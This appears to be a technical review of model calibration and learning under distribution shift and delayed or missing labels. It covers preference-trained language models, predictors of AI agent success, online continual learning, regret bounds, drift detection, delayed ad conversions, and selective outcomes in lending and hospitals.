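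The models' calibration improved more reliably than their ability to spot mistakes. On GPQA, the chance that the 7B model gave a random correct answer more confidence than a random wrong one was 58% before training and 59% after, where 50% is luck. Its Brier score was slightly worse than if it had given every answer the same constant confidence. Training lowered the model's confidence to about the right level but did little to help users tell which answers to trust. The 30B model did better, giving the correct answer more confidence than the wrong one 73% of the time.

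Difficulty is a simpler explanation for the poor results on SimpleQA than extreme shift. TriviaQA also consists of factual questions and is just as far from mathematics, yet ECE on it was 0.08 and 0.11. SimpleQA differs in that both models got 95% of it wrong. The comparison before and after training is still fair, because accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed.

### Correcting models after preference training

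Temperature scaling transfers poorly between tasks in language models too. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the researchers' own method, CALM, on four models already trained on human preferences. CALM continues training, teaching the model to answer correctly while adjusting the scale of individual tokens' scores so that its predictions become less concentrated. The researchers calibrated on general instructions and tested on multiple-choice questions, many about science and medicine. They also fitted temperatures on questions from the test domain.

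| Model | ECE, no correction | Temperature from the same domain | Temperature from another domain | CALM from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperatures leave accuracy unchanged, so the rise from 0.022 to 0.251 for Llama 3.1 is an effect of shift, not of harder questions.

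CALM improved calibration on all four models without data from the test domain, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Llama 3.1 lost two points on the test and nearly six on a set of other language benchmarks. When data from the test domain was available, ordinary temperature scaling calibrated every model better than CALM did, without reducing accuracy. Jin and colleagues also tested CALM on free-text answers, training on one set of factual questions and testing on another. CALM lowered average ECE from 0.085 to 0.067, with nearly all of the improvement coming from Vicuna and Mistral.

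### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

An agent's run provides much more evidence than a single answer, and several groups have used that evidence to predict success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple predictor on how an agent's confidence changes over a whole run, and it beat the alternatives they tried on eight benchmarks. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared this approach with predictors based on the agent's internal activity. The internal predictors had the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task environment, while token probabilities were the worst at distinguishing success from failure.

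*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) finds that training an agent to predict its own success mainly improves its estimate of which tasks it can do. It is much less clear that the agent gets better at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Part of the gain in overall scores therefore comes from better judgment of task difficulty, and that judgment may not carry over to tasks that are hard for different reasons.

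A predictor may also have to forecast outcomes for an agent that was not in its training data. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined this with 4,989 recorded runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. After each step, the predictor estimates the run's chances of success and failure. It stops the run once either estimate reaches 95%, which saves money if the estimate is right. Cao trained the predictor on runs from nine models and applied it to runs from the tenth, repeating this until each model had been left out once.

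The predictor stopped 57% of the runs early. When it predicted success, its average confidence was 96.6%, two percentage points higher than the share of those predictions that came true. When it predicted failure, it was 11 points too confident. Correcting for each agent's success rate with the odds formula for label shift reduced the 11-point gap to four, so much of the error in predicting failure came from some agents succeeding more often than others. The correction used the new agent's actual outcomes, which nobody has when the agent is first deployed.

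Three errors of more than 10 percentage points remained after the correction, and two of them persisted in later tests. Predictions that gpt-5-mini would succeed were right only 78% of the time, but their average confidence was 97%. Correcting for its success rate closed less than a quarter of that gap. Predictions that claude-opus-4.6 would fail were about 11 points too confident, although this figure is based on just 41 stopped runs. Both errors remained when Cao changed the mix of agents in the training data. They also remained when Cao changed the stopping threshold, wherever there were still enough stopped runs to judge.

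Cao also tested whether calibration differs widely between agents by training a predictor on eight agents and testing it on the other two, for all 45 possible pairs. The median difference in calibration error was 1.8 percentage points for success and 3.9 for failure, below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a general problem. However, a predictor can be badly wrong about one agent without moving the median much, because each agent appears in only nine of the 45 pairs.

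Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, leave open whether the two errors are general. The predictor was never confident enough to predict success for gpt-5-mini. For claude-opus-4.6, it predicted failure 45 times and was 6 points overconfident, but the uncertainty ranged from 11 points underconfident to 26 points overconfident. Cao recommends checking the predictor directly on each new agent before using it to stop runs early, which requires letting some runs finish and waiting for their outcomes.

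## How late labels slow learning in a changing world

Most of the models in the tests so far stayed fixed while the data changed. Many deployed models keep learning. But even a model retrained every day, like the fraud classifier that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, learns mostly from old cases.

### Learning with a delay

Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, set out a protocol for measuring the cost. Time runs in steps, and labels arrive d steps late. At each step t:

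1. A batch of new inputs arrives.
2. The model predicts their outcomes.
3. The labels for the inputs of step t − d arrive.
4. The model trains on labelled data from steps 1 to t − d. It may also use the newer inputs that still lack labels, but the total computation has a fixed limit.

The researchers hold all the labels from the start, so they can score each prediction at once.

The simplest learner ignores unlabelled inputs and waits for their labels. If labels arrive d steps late, then even a learner that learned perfectly would have, at step t, the right model for step t − d. Suppose labels take 30 days and fraudsters change their methods on 1 March. The first labels from after the change arrive on 31 March, and until then every daily update fits the model more closely to payments made before the change. Wang and You (2026), in *DT-GOL*, call this period the blind adaptation zone.

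### Delay compared with the speed of change

A 30-day delay does little harm if fraud takes a year to change and a lot if it changes in a week. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, therefore divide the delay by the duration of the drift:

ρ = d / W

where W is the number of cases over which the old relation between inputs and outcomes gives way to the new one. They test three values. If the share of cases that follow the new relation rises steadily from 0% to 100%, the values mean the following.

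| ρ | Awad and Sengar's name | First labels from the drift arrive | Largest gap between current cases and the newest labelled ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Safe | A quarter of the way through | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | Boundary | As the drift ends | 100 points |
| 2 | Unsafe | One full drift length after it ends | 100 points |

Awad and Sengar ran 15 learners on six artificial streams of 100,000 cases. The relation between inputs and labels changed at the midpoint, either at once or over 10,000 cases, and labels arrived 2,500, 10,000 or 20,000 cases late. Because one class was rare, they scored each learner by the geometric mean of the shares of each class it classified correctly, which is zero if it misses one class entirely. Scores fell on all six streams as the delay grew, apart from a small early gain for one learner.

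Awad and Sengar saw no clear difference between sudden and gradual drift, which is odd if the damage depends on the ratio of the delay to W. With a sudden drift W is 1, so even the shortest delay gives a ratio of 2,500. The reason may be that they scored whole streams, and so measured something close to the total mismatch, which depends on the delay alone. With a delay of 2,500, a sudden drift leaves the newest labels completely out of date for 2,500 cases, while a gradual one leaves them at most 25 points out of date for 12,500 cases, and the total mismatch is the same. The ratio is a better guide to how bad the worst stretch gets.

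Nobody knows W for real data, so on six real streams they set the delay at 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the stream's length. On Covertype, which records types of forest, several learners lost more than half their score at the 1% delay. On a stream of insect-sensor readings, scores hardly changed, although a drift detector had found 74 drifts there and only 45 on Covertype. The number of drifts therefore doesn't predict how much a delay lowers scores. On an electricity stream, most of the loss had already occurred at the shortest delay, about 45 cases. That stream repeats in a cycle of 48 cases, and the learners had probably been relying on the similarity between neighbouring records.

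The study also compared two remedies. Oversampling gives the learner extra examples of the rare class, often artificial ones, but when labels arrive late, these resemble past rare cases. Re-evaluation makes a second prediction for each case still awaiting its label, using a model that has since learned from other cases' labels. It recovered most of the loss on the artificial streams and raised one learner's score on Covertype by 0.25, but had almost no effect on a credit stream without detected drift. Adding oversampling to re-evaluation produced a further detectable gain in only one of nine pairings on real data.

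Re-evaluation only helps if someone can still act on the second prediction. In *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) give the example of checking a newly released app for malware, where a corrected verdict is useful even days later. A corrected prediction is less useful for a loan the bank has already paid out.

### The cost on four image streams

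Botos and colleagues tested a small image network on four collections of dated photographs. In CLOC, which has 39 million photographs, the network must identify which of 712 regions each one comes from. In CGLM it must identify which of 10,788 landmarks is shown, in FMoW the land use in satellite images, and in Yearbook the sex of American high-school students photographed between 1930 and 2013. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost when it had to wait for its labels instead of getting them immediately.

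| Dataset | 10 steps late | 50 steps late | 100 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 4.4 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| CGLM | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| FMoW | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Yearbook | 5 | 20.5 | 34 |

On CLOC, accuracy fell from 20.2% without delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps, and half of that loss came within the first ten steps of delay. Ten steps cover only 1,280 photographs, a tiny part of the stream, so the photographs seem unlikely to have changed much in that time. Botos and colleagues mention another possible cause: images of the same class tend to arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well by guessing the most recent class, almost without using the image. Even a short delay removes this shortcut. Some of the early loss on CLOC and CGLM may therefore reflect the order of the photographs, and a system whose cases don't arrive in bursts might lose less.

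Yearbook is a clearer case of a changing world. In the 1970s many male students grew their hair long, and accuracy dropped at every delay. The learner with immediate labels recovered quickly. With labels 10 steps (three years) late, the drop was deeper, and with labels 50 steps (17 years) late, recovery came much later. Part of the 34-point loss at 100 steps arose because the model could only guess until its first labels arrived, about a third of the way through the stream.

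More computation recovered only part of the accuracy lost to late labels. On CLOC, extra training at each step helped when labels were immediate but made almost no difference when they were 100 steps late, presumably because it just fitted the old data more closely. On CGLM, more computation kept raising accuracy, but the learner with late labels remained less accurate than the one with immediate labels.

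### Learning from inputs that have no labels yet

A learner that waits for labels does not use the newest inputs, although they resemble the cases it must predict more closely than its training data do. Botos and colleagues tried 12 ways of using these unlabelled inputs, from three families. One family, self-supervised methods, trains the network on tasks that need no labels, such as recognising two altered copies of one image as a pair. Another, pseudo-labelling, treats the model's own predictions as labels until the real ones arrive.

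The third family, test-time adaptation, adjusts the model to each new batch as it arrives. Its standard form changes the weights to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) explain in *WISE-ATTA* that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its top prediction, so sharpening the predictions can adapt the model to a mild shift. Moving a prediction from 60/40 to 90/10, for example, cuts its entropy from 0.67 to 0.33. Over long streams, however, small errors accumulate and performance can get worse.

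This objective can also harm calibration because it rewards higher confidence whether or not the prediction is right, and models are usually already overconfident on shifted data.

With equal computation, none of the 12 methods did better on the three larger datasets than waiting for labels, but some gained up to about two points on Yearbook. Part of the reason is that self-supervision and pseudo-labelling use about half of the computation on unlabelled images, and using that computation for a second round of training with old labels worked better. Test-time adaptation did worst on the larger datasets. Botos and colleagues suspect that it needs a fully trained model and plenty of data from a stable new distribution, while their model was still being trained and received only a little data from each new distribution.

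Their own method, Importance Weighted Memory Sampling, uses the new inputs only to choose which old labelled images to train on. The model predicts the class of each new image, and the method randomly samples stored images labelled with that class, favouring those most similar to the new one. If today's photographs show a cathedral in snow, the model trains again on old, labelled photographs of that cathedral in snow. The search adds almost no computation.

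The next table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each approach recovered. A negative figure means that it did worse than waiting.

| Dataset | Memory sampling, 10 steps | Memory sampling, 100 steps | Test-time adaptation, 10 steps | Test-time adaptation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33% | 16% | −87% | −36% |
| CGLM | 100% | 87% | −77% | −62% |
| FMoW | 140% | 45% | −480% | −159% |
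| Yearbook | 1% | 0% | 4% | 11% |

Part of the gain comes from leaving out the newest labelled images. On CGLM, replacing them with randomly chosen older ones also raised accuracy significantly, because training on the newest labels had biased the model towards data that were already out of date.

The method can correct for changes in how common certain inputs or classes are, as long as the memory holds similar cases, but it cannot learn a new relation between input and outcome until labels reflecting it arrive. Its first step also relies on the model's own predictions. If the model mistakes a long-haired boy for a girl, it will train on old portraits of girls, which could reinforce the error. Botos and colleagues attribute the failure on Yearbook to the short dataset and the difficulty of anticipating fashion, which fits this explanation.

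### Later tests of the remedies

Wang and You compared memory sampling with five other methods on 14 datasets, mostly small tables. Memory sampling ranked below FOBOS overall, a classical learner that does not account for delay, although it did much better on two breast-cancer datasets. The method was designed for image networks with a large memory, so this result limits where it applies but does not overturn the earlier result.

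Their own method uses two learners. One trains only on true labels. The other is a temporary copy that also trains on pseudo-labels, which are derived partly from how the newest inputs cluster. The system discards this copy after each prediction so that its errors cannot build up. On an artificial stream, the combination averaged 63.9% accuracy in the blind adaptation zone. An older method designed for immediate labels had the same average, but its accuracy fell by as much as 21 points after the change, compared with 13 for the new method.

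In forecasting, some of the reported success of test-time adaptation came from tests that ignored the delay. A forecast for the next 24 hours cannot be fully scored until 24 hours have passed, yet some evaluations let the model learn from the complete outcome one step later. In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) enforced the true delay in the code of four published methods that learn from past outcomes as well as new inputs. On one of five datasets, all four methods improved on the same model without adaptation. On the other four, the largest significant improvement was half a percent, and at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse. On ETTh2, an electricity transformer dataset with strong drift, every method that had a measurable effect made forecasts worse when delays were longer. Early access to outcomes had inflated the apparent gains of simpler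 correction methods by up to 110%.

Fentazi and colleagues also show how delay undermines the common safeguard of running several models and using whichever has done best lately. They ran six simple correctors, each forgetting old data at a different rate, alongside the uncorrected forecast. Using the recent best performer gave a mean squared error of 2.75 on ETTh2, worse than the uncorrected forecast's 1.29, because the system kept using a corrector for up to the full feedback delay after it had begun to fail. Taking the median of all seven forecasts, which needs no feedback, gave an error of 1.17.

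### Regret: when delay adds and when it multiplies

Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret, the difference between the total reward of the best single choice in hindsight and the reward the learner actually got:

Rₙ = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

aₜ is the learner's choice in round t, rₜ is the reward function, and both sums run over n rounds. If one fraud rule would have been right on 900 of 1,000 payments and a learner that switched between rules was right on 860, the learner's regret is 40. For a good learner, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

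Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on how the outcomes arise. In a stochastic problem they come independently from one fixed distribution, and delay adds a term:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ gapᵢ · missingᵢ

The gap is how much worse choice i is than the best one on average, and missingᵢ is the expected largest number of its outcomes outstanding at any time. In an adversarial problem the outcomes may follow any sequence, even one designed to defeat the learner. If f(n) bounds the regret without delay and at most G outcomes are missing at once, then

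regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) · f(n / (G + 1))

For example, a learner with f(n) = √n has a bound of 100 over 10,000 rounds without delay. A delay of 99 rounds raises the stochastic bound to about 110 when there are two choices whose average rewards differ by 0.1. The same delay raises the adversarial bound to 1,000.

In the stochastic case, an old outcome is as informative as a new one, so the learner is missing only the 99 most recent outcomes. For the adversarial case, Joulani and colleagues run 100 copies of the learner in rotation. Each copy gets its outcome before its next turn, but it learns from only one round in 100. When the learner eventually sees what every choice would have earned, no method can guarantee much better results under a fixed delay, because an opponent can keep the rewards the same for 100 rounds and then change them just as the first outcomes arrive.

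Joulani and colleagues could not show that delay must multiply regret in the adversarial setting when the learner sees only the reward of its own choice, and later work found that it need not. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best possible regret bound for that case as about √(TK) + √D, for T rounds, K choices and a total delay of D. The delay adds a separate term, but with a constant delay this term grows with the number of rounds, whereas the added term in the stochastic setting does not.

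A single best choice is also a weak standard when the best choice changes. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a moving target instead. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, prove a bound, up to a constant factor, of

√(d̄ · T · (P + 1))

where d̄ is the average delay and P the total distance the target moves. If the target moves a distance v in every round, P is vT, and over a long run the bound on average regret per round settles near √(d̄ · v) instead of shrinking to zero. The product d̄ · v is the distance the target moves during one delay. For a drift of length 1 spread over W rounds, v is 1/W and the product is the delay-to-drift ratio.

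Real data fall between the two extremes. Data on fraudsters who react to a bank's rules are closer to the adversarial case than data on patients with a stable disease. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) suggests one practical response: penalize the learner for each change it makes, and increase the penalty when more outcomes are missing, so that it changes cautiously when it has the least information about the present.

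### Late alarms

Many systems retrain only after a detector signals drift. The usual detectors track which predictions were right and which were wrong. ADWIN, for example, keeps a window of recent results and signals drift when the error rate in the newer part differs significantly from the rate in the older part. Such signals come late even with immediate labels because, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains, most detectors need a minimum amount of new data. Label delay adds to this wait, since the detector cannot count a mistake until the label arrives.

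Gomes and colleagues showed this on an artificial stream with sudden drifts after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 cases. With immediate labels, the drift detector ADWIN signalled soon after each drift. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, its signals came about 10,000 cases later, and the model spent longer below 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing on this task.

Oda's *What Changed?* (2026) measured the same effect with a different monitor, which compares the relation between inputs and outcomes in an older and a recent window. The monitor detected a concept change after 1,300 cases with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 with labels 2,000 cases late. Late labels did not slow its detection of changes in the inputs alone. But a detector that watched only the inputs missed every concept change in Oda's artificial streams, so it is no substitute for one that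 uses labels.

Making an error-based detector more sensitive can shorten only the wait after labels arrive, and it causes more false alarms. Even at its default settings, DDM, another common detector, raised an alarm in 80% of Oda's runs on streams where nothing had changed. After a true alarm, the system still needs labels from after the change to retrain on, and in Oda's test it needed 2,000. All these figures assume that labels are correct when they arrive, but the provisional "genuine" labels in card fraud are often wrong.

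### Calibration under delay

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy or related measures. Botos and colleagues report accuracy, Awad and Sengar the geometric mean, and Fentazi and colleagues squared error. None of them tested whether the models' confidence stayed calibrated during the delay.

Late labels can make a model's probabilities wrong without lowering its accuracy. Suppose the chance of fraud in some group of payments doubles from 2% to 4% within one label delay. A model fitted to the old labels still predicts 2%, while an up-to-date model would predict 4%. Both classify every payment in the group as genuine, so they are equally accurate, but the old model makes the bank's estimate of its losses half what it should be. A model can also lose accuracy after a change and stay roughly calibrated if its confidence falls too. We can therefore infer little from the 8.5 points of accuracy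 lost on CLOC about how far the model's confidence could be trusted.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that tracks calibration. It immediately compares the average entropy of current predictions with a reference value, and it computes the expected calibration error on cases whose labels have arrived. The entropy shows whether the model has become less certain, but not whether it should have. The calibration error can show that only for past cases. If labels arrive 30 days late, today's calibration error describes predictions at least 30 days old. Conformal methods, which adjust the size of prediction sets as outcomes arrive, rely on the same delayed outcomes.

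## Provisional and missing outcomes

In nearly all of those tests, the late labels were correct. In practice, a database often holds a provisional answer until the outcome arrives, and that answer is usually "no". For example, a shop's records show no purchase for a user who clicked an ad yesterday, whether that user will buy tomorrow or never buy. A model trained on such records can be badly miscalibrated even if nothing about the users has changed.

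### A purchase that has not happened yet

Suppose 10% of the users who click an ad eventually buy, and the delay between click and purchase follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 7 days. The share of those purchases that happen within t days of the click is then 1 − exp(−t/7).

| Age of the labels | Share of purchases made by then | Recorded purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13.3% | 1.3% |
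| 7 days | 63.2% | 6.3% |
| 30 days | 98.6% | 9.9% |

A model fitted to one-day labels gives these users a 1.3% chance of buying, although 10% of them eventually buy. Testing it on held-out labels of the same age would not reveal the error, because those labels also miss the later purchases. Post-hoc calibration on one-day labels would make a correct model worse by lowering its predictions from 10% to 1.3%.

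*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) calls the mismatch between recorded and eventual outcomes a feedback shift.

If all users have the same distribution of delays, every probability shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 5% of clicks on phone cases lead to a purchase, after one day on average, and 10% of clicks on sofas do, after 14 days on average. Labels assigned one day after the click would show a purchase rate of 3.2% for phone cases and 0.7% for sofas.

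### Modelling the chance and the delay together

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, fits two quantities for each click: the probability p that the user will ever buy, and the rate λ at which eventual buyers do so. Both depend on the features of the user and the ad. A click can contribute to the likelihood in two ways. If the user bought after a delay d, the contribution is

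p · λ · exp(−λd)

If the user has not bought by the time the click is a days old, either they never will or they are still going to:

(1 − p) + p · exp(−λa)

Taking logarithms and adding up all the clicks gives the function that training maximises:

Σ over buyers [log p + log λ − λd] + Σ over the rest log[1 − p + p · exp(−λa)]

By Bayes' rule, a user who has not bought by age a will still buy later with probability p · exp(−λa) / [1 − p + p · exp(−λa)]. In the running example, this probability is 8.8% after one day, 3.9% after seven and 0.2% after 30. The model therefore treats an early "no" as weak evidence that the user will never buy.

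The counts alone cannot separate p from λ. A one-day rate of 1.3% fits both 10% of users buying after an average of 7 days and 2% buying after an average of about 22 hours. The two cases differ in the timing of the purchases. If the average is 7 days, 52% of the first day's purchases come in its first half, compared with 63% if the average is 22 hours. Using this difference depends on the delays being exponential, because the model extrapolates from one day of data to a month.

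*Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) lists the model's other assumptions: the chance of buying stays fixed over time, a purchase never turns back into a non-purchase, and almost nobody buys after a set window, such as 30 days. The first assumption rules out concept shift.

Safari and colleagues also found the model hard to fit. On Criteo click records, it often failed to converge in the first two weeks, when few purchases had arrived. They propose fitting an ordinary model to the provisional labels, then correcting it for the share of purchases that should have arrived by each click's age. In the simplest case, this means dividing the recorded 1.3% by 0.133. Their method was about 21 times faster than Chapelle's and had a lower log loss on the eventual outcomes. The version that assumed exponential delays did at least as well as one with a more flexible distribution, although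 the real delays looked closer to the flexible one.

### Correcting false negatives with weights

Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) write in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that even a five-minute delay in updating Twitter's ad model could do serious harm. Their system therefore labels every ad "no click" as soon as it appears, and adds a second copy labelled "click" if the user clicks.

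If 10% of 1,000 ads eventually get a click, the training data contain 1,000 negatives and 100 positives. The apparent rate is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In general it is p/(1 + p). Ktena and colleagues restore the true rate by giving each positive a weight of 1 + p and each negative a weight of (1 − p)(1 + p):

(100 × 1.1) / (100 × 1.1 + 1,000 × 0.99) = 110 / 1,100 = 10%

The true p is unknown, so the weights use the model's current estimate of it. Training still provably pushes the estimate up when it is too low and down when it is too high. A second method trains on the unweighted data and converts the result b into b/(1 − b), which also gives 10% in this example.

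In a week-long live test, the weights raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% over uncorrected training, though the test did not account for advertisers' budget limits. Offline, the corrected network improved log loss by 13.5% over a constant prediction, compared with 7.8% for the uncorrected network. A measure of ranking quality rose only from 0.587 to 0.593, so most of the gain probably came from better calibration.

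The method's arithmetic requires late positives to arrive at the same rate as new ads create them. For the purchases that take 7 days on average, with 1,000 clicks and 100 purchases a day, doubling the clicks overnight would double the negatives at once but not the purchases. A model that tracked only the latest data would estimate a rate of about 5% at first and 8.2% a week later, although the true rate stayed at 10%. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that false negatives always reach the model before the matching positives, and suggest weights that change with time as future work. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) adds that the method assumes the training data have the true mix of inputs, which may introduce further bias.

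### Calibration and ranking in recent tests

Delay can also cause overprediction. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) examines the common policy of training only on settled outcomes. A purchase settles the outcome at once, but a non-purchase is settled only when the window closes, so the newest data contain buyers but no non-buyers. In the running example, 60 days of clicks and a 30-day window would give a recorded purchase rate of about 16% instead of 10%.

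On Criteo data with a true rate of 4.9%, a network trained this way was off by 3.4 percentage points on average. Tejera Vicente and colleagues reduced the error to 0.26 points by dividing the window into four periods. For each period b, the network estimates the chance hᵦ that a user who has not yet bought will do so during it. The overall chance is

p = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

The estimate for the earliest period can use very recent clicks, and only the estimate for the last period needs clicks whose whole window has passed. Yasui and Fujita's importance weights, which correct for feedback shift, did nearly as well, with an error of 0.47 points.

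All the networks ranked users about equally well. Shifting the original network's average prediction to the right level brought its log loss close to the new method's, so miscalibration accounted for nearly all of the difference. That correction used complete labels from the last day of training, which a live system would not yet have. The error measure also compares only averages, so it could miss errors that cancel out across groups of users.

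A purchase is a provisional outcome because it can be refunded. A click's label changes from "no" to "yes" if a purchase arrives late, then back to "no" if the customer gets a refund. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with data from the shopping app Taobao in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*. A model that directly predicted kept purchases overestimated their number by 24%. The overestimate fell to 4% when purchases and refunds were predicted separately and the chance of a purchase was multiplied by the chance of no refund. The two models ranked clicks almost equally well.

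One existing correction method, DEFUSE, ranked kept purchases better than a model that was never updated, but had a worse log loss (0.197 against 0.181). A company that checked only the ranking would have considered DEFUSE an improvement.

The strongest live evidence comes from the video company Kuaishou. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, use the identity

short-window rate = long-window rate × share of purchases that have arrived

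They train one part of the model on the early status of recent clicks and another on the delays of newly arrived purchases. In an eight-day test, the ratio of predicted to actual purchases was 0.990, compared with 0.961 under the existing system. They computed the results only after every click's 30-day window had ended, so provisional labels could not distort them.

### Fresh labels or mature ones

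Waiting longer reduces the number of missing purchases but makes the data older. Suppose the true purchase rate is 10% today and has been rising by 0.1 percentage points a day. A model fitted to labels from older clicks underestimates today's rate because some purchases are still missing and because the rate was lower then. The error is smallest, at 2.4 points, with a wait of about 18 days. If the rate has been rising by 0.5 points a day, the best wait is about 7 days and the error is 5.9 points.

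Whether missing outcomes or stale data does more harm depends on the system. *Personalized Interpolation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15.7% of the cases in its data from Meta led to a conversion (a purchase or another action the advertiser wants) within one day and 18.0% within seven. Using a one-day prediction for the seven-day outcome gave a normalised log loss of 0.639. A model trained after waiting for complete labels scored 0.618, and one trained on complete labels without delay, which is impossible in practice, scored 0.616. Missing conversions therefore raised the loss far more than stale data did, the reverse of Twitter's experience with ad clicks.

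Corrections such as Chapelle's are meant to avoid this choice by using fresh labels and adjusting for the outcomes that have not yet arrived. Their accuracy depends on how well they estimate the share of outcomes still missing.

### When the delay itself shifts

Suppose buyers start comparing prices for longer and the average delay before a purchase rises from 7 to 14 days. After a week, 3.9% of users have bought instead of 6.3%. A correction based on the old delays divides this by 0.632 and estimates an eventual rate of 6.2%, although 10% will still buy. The early count would be the same if the delays had not changed and users had lost interest, so that only 6.2% would ever buy.

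Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) note in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers and can change over time. *LDACP* (2024) reports that the median delay at Kuaishou is 9 minutes for one type of campaign and 50 minutes for live streams, where a tenth of conversions take more than three days. The company's system adjusts its bids about every ten minutes. If it relied on raw conversion counts, it would bid too cautiously, and new campaigns would struggle to get traffic.

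Recent delays are hard to measure because the purchases that arrive today come from clicks on many different days. If traffic doubled a week ago, 77% of today's purchases would have a delay of under a week, up from 63%, even though buyers were no faster. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each past day by the number of purchases they expect from its clicks. Their method still assumes that delays are stable within groups of similar clicks, which they acknowledge is only approximately true in production.

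### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Gomes and colleagues classify such outcomes as infinitely delayed labels. No model of delay can recover these labels, and their absence is rarely random because the lender's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

If the lender decides only from data that the model also has, the outcomes of approved applicants are a fair guide to similar applicants, but the model has to extrapolate to the kinds of applicant the lender always refuses. The problem is worse when staff use information that the model lacks. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have a predicted default risk of 20%. Half have secure jobs and a true risk of 10%, while the rest have insecure jobs and a true risk of 30%. A loan officer asks about jobs and approves only the secure half. The recorded default rate is 10%, so recalibration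 lowers the predicted risk to 10%. If the lender then automates approvals and drops the interview, 20% of borrowers with this prediction will default.

Card fraud data contain false labels as well as missing ones, because the bank counts unreported frauds as genuine payments. If cardholders never notice a fifth of the frauds that investigators miss, recorded fraud among those payments will stay 20% too low however long the bank waits. A new kind of fraud can also stay hidden if the model gives it low scores. Investigators do not check it, the cases that cardholders don't notice enter the training data as genuine, and the next model gives similar payments low scores again.

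### Outcomes that the prediction changes

Sometimes the outcome arrives, but acting on the prediction has changed it. Suppose a hospital model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating and alerts their doctors. The doctors treat all of them, which halves the risk, so 20 deteriorate. The model appears to have overestimated the risk, even though its estimate was correct for untreated patients.

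If the hospital recalibrates on these outcomes, the model will predict a 20% risk for the next group of similar patients. That is below the alert threshold of 30%, so their doctors get no alert. Without treatment, 40 in 100 deteriorate, and the next recalibration raises the predicted risk to 40% again. The predictions could keep alternating, with every second group going untreated.

The recalibrated model here estimates the risk under current practice, including any treatment the alerts prompt. The hospital can use that estimate to plan how many intensive-care beds it needs, but doctors deciding whom to treat need to know the risk both with and without treatment.

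A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of them will die, and the model will appear well calibrated partly because its predictions caused some of the deaths.

### Which remedies need randomised decisions

| Problem | What recalibration learns | Can analysts correct it without randomised or held-out decisions? |
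|---|---|---|
| The outcome is late | The rate of outcomes so far | Yes, if they know the delays |
| The lender refuses applicants using recorded data only | The risk among approved applicants | Only for kinds of applicant it sometimes approves |
| Staff also use unrecorded information | The risk among the people staff chose | Not without further assumptions |
| Doctors treat patients because of an alert | The risk under current treatment | Only if records include every important reason for treatment, and some similar patients went untreated |

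A lender can estimate the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. It then weights each outcome by one over the probability of approval, which is called inverse propensity weighting. If it approves 5% of 1,000 high-risk applicants, each of the 50 loans counts 20 times. If 15 of them default, the estimated risk is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The lender has to absorb the losses on those loans. The method can't estimate risk for a group that has no chance of approval.

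Random checks take a lot of work when outcomes are rare. If 2 payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, investigators would have to check 25,000 random payments to find about 50 frauds. They can reduce the number of checks by selecting suspicious payments more often, as long as every payment has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

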